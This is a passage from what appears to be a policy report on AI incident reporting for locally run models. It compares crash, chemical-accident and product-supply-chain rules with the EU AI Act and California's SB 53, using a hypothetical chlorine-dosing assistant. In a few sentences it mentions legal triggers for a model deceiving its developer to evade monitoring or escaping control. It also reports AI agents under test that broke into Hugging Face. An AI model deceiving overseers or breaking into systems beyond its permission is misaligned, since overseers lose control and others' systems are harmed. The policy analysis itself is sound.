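Report counts can be a very misleading guide to which product is most dangerous when some makers can see their products in use and others can't. Car crash reports are an example.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the carmakers and other companies it names to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. These systems steer and control speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. A crash must be reported if the system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. But the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the crash. Some cars transmit crash data almost immediately. Others send little or nothing, and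 because most of these cars are privately owned, the maker may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

NHTSA therefore warns that its data do not necessarily represent all crashes, and that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more. In NHTSA's first release of the data, companies cited telemetry most often as their source. For driver assistance, consumer complaints came second.

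Suppose that two makers have equal numbers of cars driving equal distances. One maker's cars have 50 reportable crashes, and its telemetry reveals 45 of them. The other's have 100, and the company hears of 20. The first maker's cars would appear more than twice as dangerous, although they have half as many reportable crashes. The published data would not help readers check whether the fleets were comparable, because companies do not have to report how many cars they have made or how far people drive them. A maker could also improve its apparent record by collecting less data.

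Developers can collect data from a deployed system and still miss serious failures if the data collection wasn't designed to include them. Ford collected data from cars to evaluate its BlueCruise system, but the programme was not designed to transmit information about crashes. According to federal accident investigators cited in Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when the investigators contacted the company a month later. Software that runs local models and sends its makers version numbers and request counts has the same limitation.

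Among driving systems, the closest parallel to an open-weight model is openpilot, open-source software that runs on devices people buy and fit to their own cars. Lambert (2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in September 2026 covering an estimated 30,000 comma.ai devices. Cars with these devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in five crashes, killing three people and injuring eleven. The agency learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and contact with the police. It has not established that the software was at fault in all five, but its early review suggests that openpilot may not have properly detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

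In its report on one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, comma.ai said the device appeared to have been running third-party software. An investigator must then find out whose version was on the device before deciding who was at fault. The same problem arises when someone downstream modifies a language model, except that there may be no device to recover.

Report totals for medical devices are also hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues (2025) studied US adverse-event reports for AI medical devices and found that a few devices accounted for most of the reports. Those devices might be unusually faulty or unusually popular, or their makers and users might report diligently. A device with no reports could be safe, or it could be unused.

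Comparisons between AI models will have the same bias. A developer that can search users' conversations, as OpenAI did for its goblins, might know of a hundred failures, while a developer whose model users download might know of three. That difference may come entirely from what each developer can see.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders have some ways to learn about local models without waiting for a developer or deployer to tell them. Each works much better for some kinds of failure than for others.

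Public incident databases depend mainly on the press and on volunteers. The OECD's monitor follows reputable news media, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, and the AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports. These methods favour events that are newsworthy or have a victim who complains. Both databases would include the poisoning of a town, but a wrong dose that an operator corrected in four seconds would reach the AI Incident Database only if the operator, or someone who had heard about it, submitted a report. Harm spread thinly over many people is also easy to miss, because no single person may suffer enough to complain.

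Users' complaints on sites that host models for download can be valuable, since the people who write them tend to know which version they were running. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A contractor might download a model once and install it at 30 utilities, while a programmer's automated tests might download the same file every night without anyone asking the model a question.

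Security researchers can also scan the internet for model servers that their owners have left open to anyone, and sometimes see which models are installed on them. These scans can reveal careless configuration and give a minimum count of running copies. They cannot show whether the models are giving good advice, and they miss every server behind a working firewall, including the water utility's if it has followed ordinary security practice.

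These gaps weaken one of the main arguments for having companies report AI failures to government. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system modelled on adverse-event reporting for medicines and devices, in which a central body collects reports rather than searching for failures itself. They argue that this would reduce the regulator's information disadvantage, because companies that develop, test or use a product generally know more about its risks than regulators do. This is clearly true of the developer of a hosted chatbot. When a model runs on a private server, however, the developer may know a great deal about how it behaved in tests but no more than the regulator about how it behaves in use. If any company knows, it is the deployer, and even there the knowledge may be held only by the employees who were on shift at the time.

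A deployer can at least find out how much it is missing without sending data to anyone. The utility could copy the Dutch study and ask its operators to keep a diary, for 15 shifts, of every time they rejected the model's advice. Suppose they asked for a dose 600 times, rejected 12 answers and reported one of those through the normal channel. The utility would know that its staff rejected 2% of the advice and reported about 8% of those rejections. A public database or an internet scan could not provide either figure. The diary would still miss wrong doses that operators accepted because they looked reasonable, so someone would also have to check a sample of the accepted advice.

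## How serious an event must be before it is reported

Suppose the water utility's operators kept such a diary and it listed a dozen rejected doses. Whether they had to report any of them outside the utility would depend on the *reporting threshold*, the severity or type of event at which a report becomes due. A threshold spares operators from reporting every odd answer and the regulator from reading about them, but it also limits what anyone can learn. A regulator that hears only about deaths can study how people died, but not how often an alert operator prevented a death.

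Wei and Heim think a threshold should capture most new hazards without overwhelming the people who read the reports. Lawmakers can base it on the outcome, a list of event types, how the system behaved or which procedure someone broke. They can also invite reports of anything.

### Where chemical law draws the line

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, bases its reporting threshold on the harm an accident causes. Its final rule, *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), requires the owner or operator of a fixed site to report, within eight hours, any accidental release of a hazardous substance into the air that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The proposed rule allowed only four hours, but the board extended the deadline to give companies more time to gather the facts.

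Annex VI of Seveso III, the European Union's directive on major chemical accidents, lists the accidents that a member state must report to the European Commission. The state has up to a year to report, but the site's operator must tell its national authority as soon as practicable.

| Consequence | US Chemical Safety Board rule | Seveso III, Annex VI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | One | One |
| Injury | One person admitted to hospital | Six people on the site, or one outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours |
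| Property damage | $1 million | €2 million on the site, €500,000 outside it, or homes outside it left unusable |
| Evacuation or sheltering | No trigger | More than two hours, and at least 500 when people are multiplied by hours |
| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone | No trigger | More than two hours, and at least 1,000 when people are multiplied by hours |
| Environmental damage | No separate trigger | Set areas and lengths, such as 10 kilometres of river |
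| Effects in another country | No trigger | Any |
| Quantity involved | Irrelevant | 5% of the amount that puts a site in the directive's upper tier |
| Near miss | No trigger | If the state finds it of particular technical interest |

Whether an event must be reported can depend on which consequences a rule counts. In May 2026, methyl methacrylate in a tank in Garden Grove, California, began to react with itself and heat up. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) recorded no injuries or damage in the first days, but more than 40,000 residents had to leave their homes, according to PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026). The US rule did not require a report based on those early facts. Under Annex VI, keeping 40,000 people away for three hours comes to 120,000 person-hours, which is 240 times the threshold.

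The European quantity rule applies whether or not the release does harm. For chlorine, the upper tier begins at 25 tonnes, so a state must report a release of 1.25 tonnes, 5% of that amount, even if the wind carries all of it out to sea. The US rule depends on harm, so it covers a small leak that kills one worker but not a large one that drifts away harmlessly.

A third rule covers near misses explicitly. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standard for process safety, employers with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. They must start within 48 hours and keep the findings for five years, but need not send them to anyone. Employers also judge for themselves what could reasonably have happened. The standard already applied at Texas City, where BP investigated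 only two of the eight earlier releases as safety incidents.

### Why the Board received half the reports it expected

In 1990 Congress told the Board to write a reporting rule. The Board opened in 1998 but did not write one, even after two government watchdogs urged it to in 2004 and 2008. In 2009 it asked for public comment, including on whether to combine rapid notice of serious accidents with slower, more systematic notice of others. Nothing further happened until February 2019, when a federal judge gave the Board twelve months to finish the rule. It took effect on 23 March 2020 and did not include the slower kind of notice.

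The Chemical Safety Board expected about 200 reports a year. It received 153 in the first 25 months, 36% of the expected rate, according to J. J. Keller's *Agency publicly posts facility-submitted data on releases* (2022). By December 2025 it had received 586, of which 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. The total works out to about 103 reports a year, roughly half the number expected.

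The forecast may have been too high. The Board based it on 1,923 accidents between January 2009 and July 2019 that had killed someone or put someone in hospital, an average of 183 a year, and rounded up to 200. Much of that information came from news stories published on the day of the accident, and the Board could check only a few of them. Such stories often leave unclear whether people who went to hospital were admitted, and a hospital visit makes an accident reportable only if the person is admitted. The yearly counts also varied widely, from 113 in 2017 to 291 in 2012, but even the lowest was higher than the 83 accidents companies reported for 2021.

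Many companies had probably never heard of the rule. The Board could match 1,625 of the old accidents to an industry, and they came from 441 industries, 253 of which had only one accident in the whole period. Fitness and sports centres had ten, car repair shops eleven, and water supply and irrigation systems eighteen. The manager of a gym with a swimming pool is unlikely to follow the work of the Chemical Safety Board. Coyle (2026), in *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data*, makes the same point about the owners of sites that seem to have missed reports. That update lists eight newly reported accidents and two others that, judging from the news, companies may have failed to report. If both were reportable, about a fifth of that month's accidents went unreported, well short of half. But this estimate leaves out any unreported accidents that never made the news.

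Some companies knew of the rule and still didn't comply. In June 2023, a gas leak in San Jose seriously injured a Pacific Gas and Electric employee. The Board told the company to report the accident, but it didn't. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $45,273 in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to AIHA's *EPA, CSB Reach First-Ever Settlement Under Accidental Release Reporting Rule* (2025). E&E News' *EPA touts first-ever deal under accidental toxic release rule* notes that the company had told the National Response Center, a federal hotline for spills and other releases, about the accident. Under the Board's guidance, sending the Board the call's reference number within 30 minutes is normally enough to comply.

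For the first year, the Board also chose to refer violations for enforcement only if a company had knowingly failed to report. It received 57 reports in that year and 96 in the following thirteen and a half months.

Reported accidents have since risen, from 83 for 2021 to 133 for 2025, according to PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026), which uses the Board's June 2026 data. The Board received 46 reports in the three months to November 2025, a rate of 184 a year, which is almost exactly the old average. The forecast may have been about right, and companies may have taken five years to learn the rule. PEER, which represents public employees and helped bring the lawsuit that led to the 2019 ruling, believes that accidents themselves are increasing.

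In PCI's figures, accidents with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91, or 52%, while those with only property damage rose from 23 to 42, or 83%. Better reporting might explain the faster rise in property-damage accidents, which are easier to overlook than casualties, but so might inflation, by pushing more repair bills past the fixed $1 million threshold. The figures are weak evidence because they cannot separate these causes. The forecast was probably somewhat high, with a fair number of reports still missing.

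The Board has had an uncertain year. The White House wanted to close it at the end of September 2026. Congress gave it $14 million to run until then, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, and a House bill would provide $8 million for the following year. In May, two of its five seats were filled, and both members' terms end in February 2027. The Board was still publishing safety material in November 2026.

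### The triggers in AI law

The main AI laws with reporting duties also set high thresholds. The table draws on *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and on the legal definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compile. New York's deadline is the one the governor's office announced when the state's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | The chlorine near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
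| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not reportable, because no harm followed |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Not reportable, because it fits none of these |
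| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Not reportable, for the same reason |

The European deadlines are outer limits. The provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market) must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it is debatable whether that includes an assistant that only advises on dosing. Under the original timetable, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026.

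The Board's eight-hour deadline runs from the release itself, whereas the European deadline runs from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The difference hardly matters for an explosion, but it matters a great deal for a wrong answer on a private server, because the European deadline does not start until someone responsible for reporting the error learns of it.

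Suppose the operator had entered 20. If a customer became seriously ill, the European duty would apply. If the utility noticed in time, cut off the water for a day to flush the pipes, and nobody was harmed, the duty probably would not apply, because a supply that returns the next day has not been irreversibly disrupted. Seveso III is far stricter about water. If a chemical accident at a covered site leaves 400 people without drinking water for two and a half hours, it must be reported.

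California's SB 53 would probably not cover even a fatal overdose caused by a model misplacing a decimal point. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A dosing error would not count as escaping control. The law makes sense for disasters, which it was written to address, but the state would learn very little from it about everyday failures.

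California's definition contains one trigger that does not require harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted this trigger when it took over California's definition. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. Lawmakers have therefore already shown that they can require developers to report a model's behavior whether or not it causes harm.

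### A thousand near misses that nobody has to report

Suppose 2,000 utilities run the same model, and at each one an operator catches a badly wrong dose once every two years. None of the laws in the table requires anyone to report the resulting 1,000 near misses a year.

Suppose also that one error in 500 gets past the operator and does serious harm. That ratio is not outlandish, since Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. All the utilities together would then have about two serious events a year, and any one utility could expect one every thousand years. The chance that a second event would strike the same utility as the first is one in 2,000. A utility that had a serious event would see it as a freak accident, because its own records would contain perhaps two or three odd doses from the past five years, all corrected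 within seconds.

A regulator that required reports only of harm would receive two a year, from different places, and would need five years to collect ten. If utilities could report near misses, and their operators reported them at the same rate as operators at the Dutch plant, who would have reported three of their 33 recoveries, the regulator would receive about 91 reports a year and have the first ten in 40 days. On average, the model would cause 0.2 serious events in that time.

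The example overstates the value of near-miss reporting because it assumes that the errors operators catch are the same kind as the ones they miss. Operators may catch absurd doses but miss plausible ones, and a thousand reports of absurd doses might lead the developer to fix only those. If both kinds of error come from the same flaw, as they might when a model misreads units, the near misses are still an excellent warning.

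### Lower thresholds, counts and lists

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold to include near misses. This would take utilities little time. The Board estimates that one of its reports takes 15 minutes, so 1,000 a year would take 250 hours, an average of seven and a half minutes per utility. Receiving large numbers of short reports isn't hard either. The National Response Center takes about 30,000 calls a year at roughly eight minutes each, for a total of 4,000 hours, or about as much as two people work in a year.

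Reading the reports properly takes more work. At two hours each, the 1,000 chlorine reports would take one analyst a full working year, and they cover only one use of one model. Sidhu and colleagues note the extra burden on authorities that review reports by hand, but they also give a reason to accept it, since some harms look trivial individually and become severe only in aggregate.

The regulator can add up errors across utilities without a description of each one. Every three months, each utility could send the model version, how many doses it recommended, how many the operators rejected, and how many of those were wrong by a factor of five or more. The regulator would expect a total of about 250 such errors a quarter, with random variation of around 16 either way. If a new version of the model doubled the error rate, the total would rise to 500, far more than chance could explain. A single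 utility would go from one such error every two years to one a year, which no one would notice. Serious events would rise from two a year to four, but four or more would occur by chance in about one year in seven even if the model had not changed.

Counts also make it possible to calculate a rate, because they include how often people asked the model for a dose. They don't reveal causes, though, and they vary with operators' logging habits. A poster in the control room reminding operators to log rejected doses could double the figure as easily as a faulty model could. Counts are probably most useful for deciding where to ask for a full account.

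A third remedy is to list the failures that must be reported whatever their outcome, as Seveso III does for a chlorine release of 1.25 tonnes. For the utility, the list might include any recommended dose at least five times higher or lower than the dose the operator entered. Software can apply this rule, so an operator who entered 2 after the model recommended 20 would trigger a report without having to decide whether the event was a near miss.

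A list of reportable events covers only failures that someone thought of beforehand. At Texas City, for example, nobody had set an upper limit for the level in the tower. Companies also exploit gaps in lists. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies did not report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague wording also lets companies avoid reporting. Carmakers facing unclear federal demands for documents about defects denied that the problems were safety defects, and one later issued a voluntary recall for a fault it had denied.

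The Board's 2022 guidance handles doubtful cases more simply, by advising any company that is unsure to report. Companies face no penalty for a needless report but can face enforcement for a missing one, and they have 30 days to correct their mistakes. AI laws could easily copy this approach. It would not help with the chlorine near miss, however, because that event clearly caused no death or serious harm.

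For models that run locally, a short list of reportable events combined with counts seems better than requiring a report of every near miss. The list would cover the failures people already fear, and the counts might reveal some they had not thought of.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is how little people report without it. The US railways copied aviation's voluntary scheme, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who must report by law, submit 90% of the reports in the main US database for medical devices and drugs.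 Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. Kesari found that when states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average.

The Chemical Safety Board's record is a reason not to expect too much from mandatory reporting. Its rule covers accidents that cause deaths, hospital admissions or million-dollar losses. The rule took 30 years to arrive, and then more than five years passed before it led to a fine. PEER objects that companies send one brief report and owe no follow-up, so the Board learns little about the many accidents it does not investigate.

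Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that a regulator can punish a failure to report only if it can discover the event some other way. A death usually leaves other evidence, but a corrected dose leaves only a line in a log on the utility's own disk. A duty to report such events would bind mainly the people honest enough to have kept the log, so the regulator depends on goodwill. In aviation, the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, some of them about hazards that no other source had revealed. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone.

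Aviation's success with voluntary reporting may not transfer to AI. The aviation regulator involved the industry early in designing the scheme, and it runs some of its other voluntary schemes jointly with trade unions. AI companies have almost no unions, and AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The users of a general-purpose model also do not share a profession, so a scheme that suits water operators may be irrelevant to a hospital clerk.

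Under Dixon and Frase's proposal, organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public could report anything they had seen. All reports would use a standard format. The main argument for this is that different people know different parts of what happened. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals, which estimated that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft were reported to the regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

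Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems succeed at both teaching and punishing, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their own mistakes. They conclude that a government that wants to do both may need separate systems. Dixon and Frase moved towards mandatory reporting in 2025, when they argued that it should cover all incidents and near misses, however minor.

Their later position would require more than anyone could enforce for failures like the utility's. Under a more modest duty, like the American workplace rule, a utility could have to investigate serious near misses and keep the findings on its own premises, as chemical plants already must, but send out only the quarterly counts. The law would require it to report actual harm, and it could choose to share the full account of a near miss. The counts would contain nothing about its customers or staff, so it would have less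 reason to withhold them, and an inspector who doubted them could ask to see the log.

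## Who must report, and to whom

An operator who wants to report a wrong dose needs someone to send the report to, and the recipient needs a reason to pass it on. The EU AI Act sets up such a reporting chain for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must inform the provider. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data from deployers and other sources on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products.

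The provider in this chain is often not the model's developer. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company that trained the utility's model released the weights but did not supply the dosing system. If the contractor sells the finished system as its own product, the contractor is the provider. If the utility commissioned the system and runs it under the utility's name, the utility is both provider and deployer, and the first step of the chain is internal to the utility. A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer that uses a general assistant for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so a utility that bought a model for searching manuals could take on a provider's duties by having operators ask it about doses.

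None of these articles requires the contractor to tell the developer anything. The Act does, however, require anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access the supplier will give. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to add fines for breaking this rule. The rule exempts open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with a contractor who downloaded the weights without telling it, so a standard clause in the licence may have to be enough.

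### When the provider does not answer

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately", and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, which include investigating the incident, assessing the risk and correcting the fault.

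This rule is clearly useful for local models, whose suppliers may have closed or stopped supporting them. But a utility cannot do most of a provider's job. It can switch the system off and describe what happened, but it probably cannot find the cause in the weights. The draft's list of ways a provider may be unreachable is also unfinished, with one entry followed by an ellipsis.

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025. It published the draft that September, and the final version had still not appeared in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Many deployers would also struggle to find the right authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name one, but only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a point of contact by that summer. Three others were awaiting final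 domestic decisions.

### The chlorine report on the European route

The chlorine advice harmed nobody, so it was not a serious incident. But Article 26(5) also imposes a duty that does not depend on harm. A deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. Under EU product law, a danger counts as a "risk" here only if it goes beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose. The utility could argue that an absurd figure does not meet that test because any competent operator would reject it. It would have a motive to do so, since reporting the risk means giving up the tool.

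Both duties apply only if the dosing system is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of water. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council excluded systems that only assist users in ways unrelated to safety, but kept any system whose failure would endanger health. A system that advises on chlorine doses seems to fall under the health criterion and so remain high-risk. But the contractor is the first to classify its own system, and the amendment's preamble ties a system's safety function to the purpose its provider gives it. A contractor that wanted to avoid the duties could therefore describe its product as "operator assistance" and treat it as not high-risk unless someone objected.

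To prevent duplicate reports, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already binds that provider to equivalent reporting. The Act itself sets a similar limit for AI in medical devices. In its draft guidance, the European Commission applies Article 73(9) to whole sectors. Water suppliers must already report serious disruptions under two directives, one on critical entities and one on network security, so the Commission concludes that AI Act reports about water need cover only fundamental rights. For example, a provider would report a system whose ranking of pipe repairs delays safe water for disadvantaged groups. Even a poisoning might not have to be reported under the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) interprets the draft the same way, with the underlying incident reported under the sector's own rules.

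However, that regime binds the utility and may not bind the contractor. Under the draft guidance's reading, a contractor whose system helped poison a town might not have to report the poisoning to anyone. Article 73(9) refers to providers rather than sectors, so its wording does not require this reading, and the final guidance may drop it.

The critical-entities directive is in one respect better for near misses than the AI Act, because it requires a report within 24 hours of any incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. A tenfold overdose could do so if it reaches the pump. But the directive covers only organisations a member state has identified as critical, which may leave out a small utility. The report would also go to an authority concerned with keeping the water running, and nothing in the directive would lead that authority to look for a language model's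 developer.

### Do the duties apply yet?

The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Those sections include the deployer's duty in Article 26, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. On the plain wording, providers already have to monitor and report, while deployers have no duty to tell them anything until December 2027 at the earliest.

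Official and independent readers disagree about when the provider's duties apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists them as applicable since August 2026 for AI in most Annex I products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting as well.

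The first reading follows the text more closely, but the second is probably right in practice. The provider's duty has formally begun, but it is difficult to identify a provider who has that duty today. Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which the amendment postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts any high-risk system that was on the market before Chapter III's application date, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today was on the market before that date.

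If a court read the wording literally, the gap would matter most for local models, whose providers depend on customers to tell them about incidents. Those customers would have no duty to do so until December 2027.

The exemption for older systems will last much longer than the gap. According to the amendment's preamble, it covers every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If the contractor first sold its dosing system in November 2027, it could keep selling identical copies for years without taking on the new duties. Hosted services would probably lose the exemption soon because they change often, while a file on an isolated server may not change for a decade. The exemption is therefore likely to last longest for the systems that outsiders are least able to observe. It would also give the contractor a reason not to replace an ageing model with a better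 one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these could include the chlorine system if the utility counts as a public authority.

### What the developer owes

A separate part of the Act, Article 55, requires developers ("providers") of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

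Many models that fit on a utility's server fall below this line. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore have taken

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a quarter of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk for some other reason, its developer would have no duty to report incidents, whether or not the weights were open.

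Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it does not remove the duty to report incidents. It affects reporting only indirectly, because the contractor may have no document that describes the model's known weaknesses and could help it recognise an incident. A separate exemption covers whole AI systems released under open licences, but it ends when someone uses such a system for a high-risk purpose.

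A downstream modifier can become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but few will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of manuals and dosing records would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, 1/100,000 of that threshold. Compression generally takes even less, although it too can introduce flaws. The contractor could still be the provider of the dosing *system*, with the duties described above.

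Developers of general-purpose models may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. Signatories agree to look for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to tell users, companies that build on the model, downstream modifiers and others about any channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. Their incident reports should include any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission gave signatories a year's grace, until 2 August 2026, before enforcement.

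Commitment 9 suits local models better than most of the Act does, because a developer can do everything on this list without telemetry. Its weakness is that nobody downstream has to use the reporting channel. A developer might also satisfy much of the commitment by putting an email address in a licence file that no operator reads. Developers supply near-miss data only as part of a report about a serious incident, so a thousand dosing errors that were all corrected before anyone was poisoned would produce no report.

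Even when an accident happens on a developer's own computers, it can be unclear whether it must be reported. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require the same of future ones.

Reports about models and reports about systems can also go to different offices. Under the 2026 amendment, reports about a high-risk system go to the AI Office if the same company or group made both the system and the model, except in certain areas such as critical infrastructure. If a contractor builds a system on someone else's weights, reports about it go to a national authority. That authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could connect incidents in several countries to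 one model. The Act leaves it to the Commission to contact the developer.

California's SB 53 requires only developers to report incidents. Those who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public may report to the same office, but deployers are not required to. When a model runs from downloaded weights, the duty falls on the party with the least information, and the utility's staff could legally stay silent.

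### Sending information up the supply chain

REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, has a rule that the AI Act lacks. Article 34 requires every company in a supply chain to pass new information about a substance's hazardous properties to the next company up, whatever the substance is used for. Companies must also pass on anything that casts doubt on the precautions in the supplier's safety data sheet, but only for uses that the supplier has identified. Distributors must relay what they receive.

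Article 34 requires reports even when no one has been injured, and it does not exempt small firms. A workshop with three employees must tell its supplier if it finds that a solvent damages the recommended gloves. The workshop does not need to know who made the solvent, because each company only has to know its own supplier.

If the same rule covered AI models, a reproducible dosing error would count as a hazardous property. The utility would tell the contractor, and the contractor would tell the developer, either directly or through the site where it downloaded the model. Only the developer can retrain the model.

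Article 34 is a good model for who should tell whom, but there is little evidence about how often companies obey it. The messages pass between private companies, and the article does not require anyone to send a copy to a regulator, so there is no official count. The article also sets no deadline, and a single company that ignores a message can stop it from going further.

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act avoids the relay by sending information straight to the regulator. It binds anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know that the agency has already been adequately informed. The agency's guidance generally allows 30 days. (Chlorine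 sold to disinfect drinking water comes under US pesticide law instead, which requires the company that registered the product to report harmful effects.)

Downstream modifiers of models are roughly like chemical processors, and a site that hosts model files is like a distributor. An AI version of section 8(e) would therefore bind the developer, the contractor and probably the hosting site, but not the utility, which only uses the product. The contractor would have to report the wrong dose if the operator mentioned it and the contractor could reproduce it, but would have nothing to report if the operator said nothing.

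The evidence on compliance with section 8(e) is mixed. The Intercept reported in 2021 that the EPA had received at least 1,240 section 8(e) reports since January 2019, or more than 30 a month. But when the agency offered reduced penalties in the 1990s, companies handed over thousands of studies they had not previously submitted. Many companies had evidently misunderstood the duty or hoped their failure to report would go unnoticed.

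European law will soon impose an upstream reporting duty for software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. From December 2027, the same law will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This is very close to REACH's rule, and it shows that lawmakers do not consider open-source supply chains too complex for such a duty. But the duty covers only vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The contractor might have to tell the developer if it found that a crafted document could make the model recommend ten times too much chlorine, but it would not have to if the model made the same error without such a document.

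| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Where the chlorine report stops |
|---|---|---|---|
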